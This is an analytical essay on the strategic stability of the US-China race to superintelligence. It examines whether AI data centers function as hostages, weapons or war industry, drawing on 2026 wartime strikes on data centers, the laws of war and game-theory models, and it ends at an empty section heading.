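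Even so, *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, reaches similar doubts by different reasoning. It questions whether sabotage can stop a rival's progress and lists this among the reasons MAIM may be unstable. The strike model covers only physical attacks on compute, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are probably unnecessary. The model's analyst leaves open whether cyberattacks or economic pressure could work better.

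A delay of a year could still be very valuable to a government that was six months behind. If its own research continued undisturbed, it might turn that gap into a six-month lead. But the rival would then have the same reason to attack. The earlier formula for preventive war also needs an adjustment, because it treats a successful attack as the end of the danger. Let r be the chance that the rival still gets the decisive lead later. If the government expects no attack, striking pays only when

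A < (1 − r)L.

With A at 20 and L at 25, an attack would be worthwhile if it ended the danger for good, but not if the rival still had more than a 20 percent chance of winning.

The analyst also thinks that the time gained by bombing would be poorly used. The victim would probably move its projects into hardened sites under military control and treat AI as a weapon. Neither government would have much reason to use the extra years for safety research or an agreement that both could trust.

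### Dozens of targets or hundreds

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The strike model gives a conservative estimate of several dozen targets, including chip factories. Part of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. The strike model relies on data from Epoch, which treats a group of buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart. The model's analyst concedes that a single site might contain several targets. RAND's category of AI-related targets is also broader and could include the power plants that, in Delaney's account of MAIM, a rival might attack along with the compute.

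The number of sites an attacker would have to hit depends on how much compute it wants to destroy. The 86 sites that Epoch tracked in September 2026 hold 44 percent of the world's compute, and the United States has roughly 72 percent, so even if all 86 were American, they would hold only about 61 percent of American compute. Destroying half of American compute might therefore take strikes on several dozen sites, but destroying 90 percent would mean hitting many smaller ones too. Epoch's separate database of chip clusters has more than 500 entries worldwide. The number could be lower if Epoch has missed some very large sites. It could also rise if developers spread training across more sites. *Data Centers 2026*, from Data Center Richness, describes the ability to train one model across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry.

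"Dozens" of targets seems about right for seriously damaging American compute, and "hundreds" for trying to eliminate nearly all of it. China has far less compute, so an American attack would need to hit fewer targets. The two sides of this dispute mostly agree on the implications. The strike model's analyst considers a Chinese attack almost infeasible and an American one enormously difficult.

The number of sites an attacker must destroy still matters because it affects what the attack would look like. If destroying a handful could set the owner back several years, a government might rely on saboteurs inside the companies, or present a small strike as a limited act and offer talks. Attacks on dozens of sites across a nuclear power's territory would look like the start of a general war.

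### An attack that uses up no compute

In the silo example, an attacker with ten-warhead missiles destroyed 4.8 missiles for each one it used, while an attacker with single-warhead missiles used more than it destroyed. An attacker that strikes data centers uses up missiles or drones but none of its own compute, so every site it destroys improves its relative position in AI, however many weapons the strike takes.

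If an attacker spent $1 billion on weapons to destroy a $35.8 billion site, it would also have a cost advantage of about 36 to 1, well above the 10 to 1 ratio that alarmed Wohlstetter.

A country that is behind in compute has to destroy much more to catch up than the leader has to destroy to widen its lead. The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, so China would have to destroy 86 percent of American compute to draw level. The United States could double its lead, from about 7 to 1 to about 14 to 1, by destroying half of China's.

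These ratios overstate the attacker's advantage, partly because destroyed compute can be rebuilt. A missile destroyed in its silo can't be replaced during a war that may last a day, but a data center has to stay out of action for months or years to change who reaches superintelligence first. The most effective attacks would also hit chip factories that the attacker needs. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States, and the strike model's analyst expects that a Chinese attack on American suppliers would severely damage China's own data center construction.

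The victim could also strike the attacker's data centers, since losing its own data centers would not affect its missiles. If the United States and China each destroyed 90 percent of the other's compute, the United States would still have about seven times as much as China.

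## Data centers attacked in war in 2026

Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers in 2026. As far as the public record shows, none of them was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. But the attacks are the best evidence so far of what drones and missiles do to these sites, how much users can recover afterward, and whether the prospect of retaliation deters governments.

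### Iran's attacks on Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The next day, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted their power and triggered fire suppression systems, whose water caused more damage. Vogt and Kollars report in their Modern War Institute article that banks and payment platforms lost digital services, and that an attack a month later damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai.

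Iranian state media said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force behind the attacks, chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. This is possible, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the US military. But the contract doesn't show that any military work was running in Bahrain.

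Iran's other targets suggest a broader aim. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, says Iran also fired at refineries and tourist attractions as part of a strategy of answering military power with economic pain. The IRGC published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to hit. Vogt and Kollars think Iran wanted to punish American companies and the local organizations that relied on them, and to threaten further punishment if it didn't get what it demanded.

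A ceasefire followed, but President Trump declared it over in July. On July 21, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*), but CNN found extensive damage in satellite images of the site.

Iran gave two reasons for this attack. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) reported that the IRGC was retaliating for American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. CNN reported that Iran justified the attack by saying Amazon provided cloud services to US military intelligence. Only the second is a reason to disable this particular site, since Iran could have retaliated against almost anything American. Iran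 may have meant both, but the IRGC would hardly have needed the nuclear plant as an excuse if its main aim had been to stop the site's military use. The March attacks on the Emirati sites look even more like punishment.

Iran was fighting the United States and Israel, but the people who couldn't use their bank's app were mostly in the Gulf. An attacker who harms a third party has to hope that the third party, or the company that owns the site, will pressure the enemy government.

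In October, during another pause in the fighting, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the war resumed (Connor Martin, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Council on Foreign Relations). The warning is closer to Schelling's power to hurt than the March strikes were, because Iran was trying to gain something by threatening damage it had not yet done.

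Planners in the Gulf have taken the danger seriously. Martin notes that Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus that Iran has explicitly threatened, was originally meant to cover ten square miles and is now reportedly under review. Insurance for data centers in the region has become more expensive, and some insurers won't cover certain risks. Still, Gulf governments remain committed to AI, and Vogt and Kollars found investment continuing in Saudi Arabia and Oman.

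### Russia and Ukraine exchange strikes

Russian forces began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers in September. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that by October 8 the strikes had damaged or destroyed the facilities of at least eight companies. The strikes, which Russia's Defense Ministry called a "forced digital detox," disrupted internet service and television broadcasts.

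Ukraine then hit five Russian sites in eleven days. The dates below come from *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

| Date | Site | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; the whole site shut down |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | The whole site went offline |
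| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage to a building still under construction |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | The company disclosed little |

Yandex is Russia's largest technology company, with a search engine, a cloud business and its own AI models. Its network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal on the first day, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Problems spread to email, banking, ride-hailing and the state railways. Arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed sessions.

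Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, confirmed the attack on its site but said its services were working normally, which would be expected if most of the site was not yet in use. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that Sberbank planned to install about 120,000 servers there and finish construction in early 2027. The regional governor said that night's drone attack on the city killed one person and damaged several residential buildings.

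The evidence that Ukraine was retaliating is strong. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation. President Zelensky did not claim them, but *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion." Ukraine also had an economic motive. It had spent months attacking Russian refineries and the warehouses of Russia's largest online retailers, and attacking data centers was another way to make the war costly for Russian businesses and civilians.

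It is less clear that Ukraine meant to damage Russian AI. Sasovo, the first site it hit, housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company used to train neural networks. Sberbank's site was also an AI hub. But an attacker who wanted to hit the largest data centers and cause the most disruption would have chosen much the same targets. The Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, whose drones hit Kaluga, drew attention to the site's size. In Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026), Fire Point calls it Yandex's largest data center, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts.

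Russia's motives are harder to judge. The phrase "digital detox" is a taunt rather than a military explanation. The campaign also fits with Russian attacks on the power grid, which aim partly to wear down Ukrainian morale. But armies use civilian networks too, so Russian commanders may have expected some military benefit.

### What users lost and what they recovered

In September, AWS concluded that it could not recover the data and resources hosted only at two of the damaged Gulf sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible.

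By November 10, Yandex had also restored access to nearly all (97.16 percent) of the customer data in its cloud, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The rest was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Yandex automatically stored copies of ordinary uploaded files at several data centers, but customers who rented virtual machines were responsible for backing them up themselves.

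The computing equipment has been much harder to replace. The sites that Ukraine hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) cites a newspaper report that full repairs could take up to six months. Other experts predicted longer delays. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia can't easily buy. Yandex moved work from Sasovo to other sites within a day, but warned customers that it might have little room for new work.

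So the owners could copy their data in advance but not their chips, just as AI developers can copy model weights but not the clusters that train them. The Yandex attacks also exposed a weakness in ordinary backup plans. Companies usually design these plans for accidents, which rarely happen at several distant sites in the same week. Yandex had practiced for the loss of one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three in four days.

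After the attacks, Yandex opened new sites at secret locations and made backups the default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reported that other Russian companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. An agreement to keep AI data centers exposed would forbid hiding sites and spreading them out, at least for the largest AI projects.

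### Did the threat of retaliation restrain anyone?

Russia had good reason to expect Ukraine to retaliate. Ukrainian drones had already reached refineries and warehouses deep inside Russia, and Russian data centers were at least as easy to damage. Russia also had a great deal to lose, because its laws require companies to keep their data in the country, while Ukraine had moved critical data to servers in allied European countries. Russia attacked anyway, which is a clear failure of deterrence, although Russian commanders may have overestimated their air defenses.

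Ukraine may have been more willing to strike back because its important data was safe abroad, which gave it less to fear from another round of attacks. In Schelling's terms, Ukraine had moved some of its hostages out of Russia's reach while Russia's were still exposed.

In the Gulf, the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to Iran's strikes. CNN counted at least five data centers that the two countries had hit by early August, including the Bahrain site, which Iran hit twice. Iran was already under heavy bombardment, with American forces striking it for ten nights in a row in July, so the possible loss of another data center probably didn't matter much by comparison.

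Cases in which a threat deterred an attack are harder to find, because a government that decides not to attack usually leaves no evidence. Russia and Ukraine fought for more than four years before they began destroying each other's data centers in large numbers. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had hit a Ukrainian government data center with a cruise missile early in the invasion, but no sustained campaign followed. Fear of retaliation might explain part of the delay. Simpler explanations are that other targets seemed more important, or that Ukraine did not yet have enough long-range drones.

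### When a data center is a lawful target

The main legal test comes from Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. An attacker may deliberately target an object only if it is a military objective, which requires two things:

1. The object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

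Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States and Iran have not ratified it, but lawyers generally regard the test as customary law that binds every country.

The law has no middle category for a building that civilians and soldiers share. If the military use of a data center satisfies both parts of the test, it is a military objective, even if most of its customers are hospitals and shops. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that data centers carry no label showing which ones hold military data.

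If American forces were using the Bahrain site for intelligence work, it would probably meet the first requirement. The second is harder to meet, because the backups that protect civilian customers also protect military ones. If the armed forces could move their work to another region within minutes, destroying the building might give Iran very little military advantage. Iran also could not satisfy the test by listing companies, because an Amazon contract with the Pentagon may help explain what one data center does but doesn't make every Amazon building a lawful target.

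The word "purpose" covers intended future use, so a data center under construction can qualify as a military objective. An attacker would still need good evidence of a planned military use, and Sberbank's ownership of the Balakovo site is not enough.

Even when a site qualifies, the attack must be proportionate. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attacker can foresee that hitting a power station may cut power to a nearby hospital, but he may not know which customers depend on a cloud data center. Lawyers also disagree about how to count lost data. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that data is not an "object" in the legal sense. On that view,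 the permanent loss of a customer's files might count for little unless it led to physical harm.

Article 52 of the treaty also prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers could not by themselves make Yandex's data centers lawful targets. Each site would have to pass the test on its own. Economic harm does not ordinarily count as a military advantage. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and treats objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight as lawful targets, such as oil facilities whose revenue funds a war. An enemy could use the same reasoning to justify attacks on American data centers that support the wartime economy.

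### How a strike on an AGI project would differ

Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they attacked data centers, so they were bearing most of A, the losses from starting a war. The only further losses from attacking data centers were the weapons used and any extra retaliation. Proposals to prepare strikes against a rival's AGI project, such as the one in Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), concern a different decision, because a government that attacked such a project in peacetime would risk all the losses of a war.

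Bombing an AGI project would also raise a different legal question, because Article 52 governs how countries fight, while the UN Charter governs whether they may use force at all. The Charter permits force in self-defense if an armed attack occurs, or with the Security Council's approval. The Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor in 1981. A government that bombed an AGI project would have to convince others that the project was already an imminent threat, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, and not one that might appear in a few years.

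Stopping an AI program would probably also take far more strikes than disrupting civilian life. Ukraine disrupted daily life across Russia by hitting sites with about a tenth of the country's data center capacity. In the strike model, a single attack on most of a country's existing compute barely delayed superintelligence. The two cases are not strictly comparable, since Russia's total includes ordinary cloud servers.

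None of the attacks tested this directly, because none hit a site that was training a frontier model. The Kaluga data center was designed for about one-sixteenth of the gigawatt that a single training run may soon need. Mikhail Klimarev, who leads the activist group Internet Protection Society, said that the October strikes had set Russia "far behind in the AI race." Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expects them to set Russian AI back further but barely affect the global race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Nobody in either war had to decide whether to attack a rival that might be months from superintelligence, or whether to strike before losing an AI lead.

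The October strikes show that a country can bomb data centers inside a nuclear power without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukrainian drones had been hitting refineries and other Russian infrastructure long before October, so Moscow could treat the data centers as one more target in an ongoing campaign. If Chinese missiles hit an American data center in peacetime, the president would have no earlier attacks to compare it with and might have only minutes to judge whether more missiles were coming.

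## Which side of the line AI compute falls on

In those few minutes, the president would have to guess why China had fired the missiles. It might have hit the data center to hurt Americans, to slow an AI project, or to disable something that American forces relied on, and the wreckage would look the same in every case. The criteria of the hostage test are whether the owner values the asset, whether the attacker gains anything beyond hurting the owner, and whether the owner can still retaliate afterward.

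Large data centers are valuable to their owners. Replacing all the large sites that Epoch AI tracks would cost about $600 billion, and customers would lose services they rely on in the meantime.

AI compute also fails a condition that a city nearly meets. Williamson recommended collateral that is worthless to the holder, so that the holder has no reason to act against an owner who has kept every promise. Burning a rival's city in peacetime does little to make the attacker better armed, but destroying a rival's training cluster slows its AI program, if only by months. The attacker therefore has a reason to strike even if the rival has kept its promises.

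But losing a data center doesn't disarm its owner, which makes compute different from a missile silo. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that nuclear weapons are not networked, that their missiles can run on technology familiar in the 1950s, and that many American missiles are on submarines hundreds of feet underwater. The United States could still destroy China's cities the day after losing every American data center.

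The same three answers apply to an arms factory in a long war. Most AI compute today is probably best described as war industry, but there are good arguments for calling it a hostage or a weapon instead.

### Hostage, weapon or factory

The best reason to call compute a hostage is that bombing it would achieve little beyond causing pain. In the strike model, a single attack on existing compute hardly delayed superintelligence. An attacker who believed that result would expect to cause great pain but gain very little time, so compute would come close to meeting the condition for being a hostage, even though it fails that condition in principle.

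This is awkward for MAIM, because its threat of sabotage deters by denial only if sabotage would slow the rival. But the better sabotage works, the more reason a government has to use it without provocation.

Compute is also a small hostage compared with the ones both countries already hold. James Fearon, whose bargaining model linked first-strike advantages to war, makes a related point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He writes that any new ways of harming a population through AGI would only add to "the condition of mutual hostages that already exists." If the danger to Shanghai does not restrain the Chinese government, the danger to Huawei's servers in Inner Mongolia probably won't either. Data centers might matter more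 in smaller disputes, where nobody would believe a threat to destroy Shanghai.

The argument for calling compute a weapon rests on what its owner could later do with it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner of an AGI race dominates the loser completely, which leaves the loser with no second strike. Goldstein and Salib describe one way this might happen, taken from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Superintelligent AI would find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. On this view, a training cluster is part of a disarming weapon under construction. The hostage test misses this danger because it considers only whether the owner can retaliate after losing the data center, not whether the rival can retaliate if the owner keeps it.

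Fearon thinks a disarming strike would be very hard to carry out even with AGI. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and randomize its attack routes. If AI made the oceans transparent, nuclear powers could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, a weaker state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's country in advance.

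This is a convincing argument that no sensible leader could be confident of success, but it is less reassuring about how governments would behave while trying to protect their forces. Fearon accepts that AI might improve a first strike's odds of success against today's forces, and that the measures taken in response could be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that those measures might include giving more people the authority to launch, or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. Both would make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

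Compute also lacks a feature that made exposed missiles so dangerous: their owner could fire them before the enemy destroyed them. The owner of a half-trained model would have to finish training it first, which is slower. Mazarr observes that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. An owner who fears sabotage therefore has a reason to hurry, and probably to cut corners on safety.

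The factory comparison fits if AI takes a long time to become military power. Fearon argues that even brilliant ideas from an AGI would have to pass through factories, production lines and thousands of decisions about how to use them. He suspects that the most important military effect would be a more efficient defense industry. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND assumes that countries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into their economies and armed forces. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that turning AGI into power could sometimes be unworkable.

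The delay would depend on what the AI produced. A model that designs better aircraft might not change the military balance for ten years, but one that can break into an enemy's command network might change it as soon as training ends, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. The faster a country can turn a data center's output into usable force, the more the data center resembles a missile silo.

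### Five data centers

The general answer hides large differences between sites, as five simplified cases show.

| Site | Does the owner value it? | Does the attacker gain only the owner's pain? | Can the owner still retaliate? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves only consumers | Yes | Nearly | Yes | City |
| Trains a model that a rival believes will be decisive | Yes | No | Yes, for now | Arms factory about to deliver a new weapon |
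| Runs missile defense | Yes, as a weapon | No | Yes, unless its missiles need the defense to survive | Missile silo |
| Mixes civilian and military work | Yes | No | Depends on the military work | City beside a bomber base |
| American-owned, in a third country | The company and the host do; Washington may care less | Mostly | Yes, but it may choose not to | Hostage whose family may not pay |

The consumer site would be a better hostage if its owner could not switch its chips to research. An attacker trying to slow a country's AI program would probably attack other targets first, but would have some reason to destroy this site too.

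Whether a training cluster deters or invites an attack depends largely on what the rival believes about it. *Against racing to AGI* describes a government that wrongly concludes, perhaps because its opponent has begun to hide such work, that a particular data center is training the most advanced AI yet, and considers firing missiles at it. A missile silo is easier to identify by sight. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, and sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. That uncertainty might make a cautious government wait, but a frightened one might attack early to avoid missing its last chance.

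The missile defense site is dangerous because disabling missile defense for half an hour may let an attacker's missiles through, whereas slowing a training project requires keeping the chips out of action for months. Spare capacity elsewhere protects the defense only if it can take over almost at once. The attack would be a natural way to open a nuclear war, even though it wouldn't destroy the owner's missiles, and an owner who saw it coming would have good reason to act first.

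An attacker cannot destroy the mixed site's military servers and keep its hospital records as a hostage. But the civilian work may give the site some protection. Mueller notes that placing likely targets near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable, because an attack on those targets seems more likely to escalate. MAIM recommends the opposite, building data centers in remote areas.

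The owner of a mixed site may also struggle to tell what an attacker wanted. *AI Sovereignty* predicts that some operations will target economic rivals rather than armies, for instance by disrupting AI research in quantum computing, biochemistry or materials. A government that mistook such an operation for the start of a war might respond far too strongly.

An American-owned data center abroad is a poor hostage. Much of the harm from an attack falls on local customers, as it did when Iran hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and an American president would probably be slower to go to war over a building in Abu Dhabi than over one in Texas. A rival that wanted to punish the United States might therefore start with sites abroad. If American companies moved much of their training overseas, the same rival could slow American AI without attacking American territory.

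### How afraid a government would have to be

The formula for preventive and preemptive attack can show when these differences matter. As before, A is a government's loss from a war it starts, B is its loss from a war its enemy starts, and L is its loss if it waits and no attack comes. If L is smaller than both A and B, striking first leads to a smaller expected loss than waiting when the chance of an enemy attack, p, exceeds (A − L)/(B − L).

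| Situation | A | B | L | Striking first pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliatory forces don't need AI; losing the race is a setback | 60 | 65 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Retaliatory forces don't need AI; losing the race is serious | 60 | 65 | 35 | 0.83 |
| Retaliatory forces don't need AI; losing the race is worse than war | 60 | 65 | 70 | Pays even at p = 0 |
| AI runs the retaliatory forces; losing the race is a setback | 40 | 100 | 10 | 0.33 |
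| AI runs the retaliatory forces; losing the race is serious | 40 | 100 | 35 | 0.08 |

The numbers are only illustrative. In the first three rows, A and B are close together because destroying data centers does little to stop the owner's nuclear missiles. A government that expects to lose only 10 by waiting would have to be more than 91 percent sure of an attack before striking first made sense, so fear of being hit first would be a weak reason to bomb data centers.

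If the government expects to lose 70 by waiting, striking is the better choice regardless of what its rival intends, but only if the government believes that bombing will work. After the earlier correction for a rival that recovers, with A at 60 and L at 70, striking is better than waiting only if the rival has less than about a one-in-seven chance of still winning the race. Few governments could be that confident if an attack would probably gain them only a year or two.

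If states agree to leave their AI data centers exposed, an attack on them is more likely to succeed. As long as nuclear forces can work without the data centers, the main effect is to encourage preventive attacks.

In the last two rows, missiles depend on data centers for warning, targeting or command. A first strike may then cripple the other side's retaliation, so A falls to 40, and a side that waits may lose its own ability to retaliate, so B rises to 100. With L at 10, a one-in-three chance of an enemy attack is enough to justify striking first. Exposure then encourages preemptive attack as well, for much the same reason that unprotected bomber bases did.

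The two motives also reinforce each other. If the forces are independent of AI, raising L from 10 to 35 lowers the threshold only from 0.91 to 0.83. If the forces depend on AI, the same change lowers it from 0.33 to 0.08, so a fairly weak warning could start a war.

Governments can avoid much of this danger by keeping their nuclear forces independent of data centers, and Fearon expects them to isolate those forces more thoroughly as AI improves. Conventional forces may come to depend on AI sooner. If American commanders relied on a few data centers to direct drones over the Taiwan Strait, China would have a reason to hit those sites in the first hour of a war, and the United States would have the same reason to hit China's. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI sector to coerce or weaken it. Such attacks would hit targets deep inside a nuclear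 power's homeland, even if the war had begun far away with conventional weapons.

Fearon and Mueller consider different motives more dangerous, but their judgments are compatible because Fearon is discussing attacks on nuclear weapons and Mueller is discussing attacks on AI development. Fearon thinks that a planned attempt to disarm a nuclear power is unlikely, and that mutual fear in an intense crisis is the greater risk. Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant path from the AGI race to war.

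### What would a country lose by coming second?

For data centers that don't control weapons, the answer depends mostly on L, and estimates of L differ enormously. Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, a United States that lost the race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. For example, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, because nobody would believe it would start a nuclear war over that.

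Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about conventional war. It argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily because armies adapt to each other, and that policymakers who accept this should see little reason for preemptive or preventive attacks.

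*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is much more pessimistic. It puts the chance at more than 50 percent that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. If complete subjugation counts as a loss of 100, a 50 percent chance of it gives an L of 50, which is below an A of 60. A 70 percent chance gives an L of 70, and a strike that permanently ended the danger would be the better choice. In this example, the choice between peace and war depends on whether the chance of domination is 50 or 70 percent, and no intelligence agency could measure it that precisely.

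The calculation also changes if the attacker expects a limited response. Setting A at 60 assumes that an attack leads to a general war. If a small, deniable act of sabotage has only a 10 percent chance of starting such a war, its expected harm to the attacker is 6. The sabotage would then be worthwhile even with L at 10, provided it had a better than 60 percent chance of ending the danger permanently.

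Mueller thinks some attacks are certainly too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure in advance where the threshold is. But he expects the attacks that are easiest to hide to have more limited effects. A saboteur might corrupt one training run without being caught, but crippling the whole American AI industry by force would take far more than a few small attacks.

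### When one side has more to lose

The United States would lose much more compute than China in an exchange of attacks on data centers. If each destroyed half of the other's compute, the United States would lose 36 percent of the world's total and China 5 percent, going by Epoch's estimates of their shares. Mueller compares this kind of trade to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen in chess, which a state that is losing the AI race might gladly do. He therefore thinks a threat to retaliate only against the attacker's AI sector would probably be too weak to deter an attack.

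As a rough calculation, suppose the victim always replies in kind to the limited attack, which has an expected cost of 6. If losing half its compute would cost China 1 and the United States 7, the total cost of attacking is 7 for China and 13 for the United States. With L at 10 for both, China could gain from an attack if it had a better than 70 percent chance of ending the American threat, but the United States could not gain even if success were certain.

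China would probably value each chip more, because it pays about two and a half times as much to replace the same computing power. If its loss is 2.5 instead of 1, its attack would need a better than 85 percent chance of success. It would still risk less than the United States, but the gap is smaller than it appears from counting chips alone.

A threat against China's AI data centers may be too small to deter it, so Washington could threaten something outside the AI sector, such as Chinese ports or military bases. China would then have more to lose, but it might doubt that the United States would escalate a dispute over data centers into a wider war.

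The calculation also gives both countries the same chance of success, which is unrealistic. China would have to destroy many more sites, and the strike model's analyst considers a Chinese attack almost infeasible. So although China has less to lose in an exchange, it is also less able to carry out a decisive attack.

Mueller suggests that China might prefer to follow close behind, let American companies make the breakthroughs, and then put the technology to better use. In that case, China would want American data centers to keep running, because an attack would destroy some of the research its spies hoped to copy.

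The leader has its own reason to attack, which is to keep its lead. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to rivals. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Such an exercise need not lead to an attack, and might well persuade officials that one would fail. But Chinese planners have reason to worry about an American strike even though the United States is ahead.

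### What the game models add

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the same rivalry as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead.

To see how this can happen, suppose each country gets an illustrative payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country does better by committing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

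Root's first game produces mutual sabotage even without preemptive strikes. This fits the preventive case above, in which a government attacks without expecting to be attacked. Adding preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable, as does adding "wonder weapons," sudden military breakthroughs that AGI might make possible.

Root finds that repeated play also makes matters worse, even though repetition often helps players cooperate by letting each punish the other later for cheating. With the payoffs above, a country that breaks a truce gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round. The truce can last only if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Part of the explanation may be that a race to AGI might not offer that chance if the winner could end the contest.

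*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), an earlier RAND paper, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. The model leaves out attacks, so it can't be used to judge whether exposed data centers are dangerous, but it is useful for thinking about L. The country that comes second still benefits, because it can adopt the technology once the other has developed it. If that benefit is large, a country loses much less by waiting than the winner-takes-all view assumes.

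Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each country, which is nearly the opposite of Root's conclusion from his first game. Root comes closer to their view when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes human control or spreads to terrorists. He finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation to limit the spread of the technology. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of AGI exceed the advantage of getting there first. So the game theorists disagree largely about what countries stand to win or lose, which cannot be settled mathematically.

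Officials may judge those stakes differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would keep their estimate of L low and make preventive war less likely. But the paper warns that fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis, even if no such strike were possible.

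## Whether to expose or protect AI data centers

Opponents of agreed exposure point out that during the Cold War each superpower protected enough missiles to strike back after any attack, while supporters point out that neither could protect its people and that in 1972 both agreed to stop trying. Schelling's stable balance needed both conditions, so which side the history favors depends on whether an AI project is more like a retaliatory missile or a missile defense.

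### The case for protection

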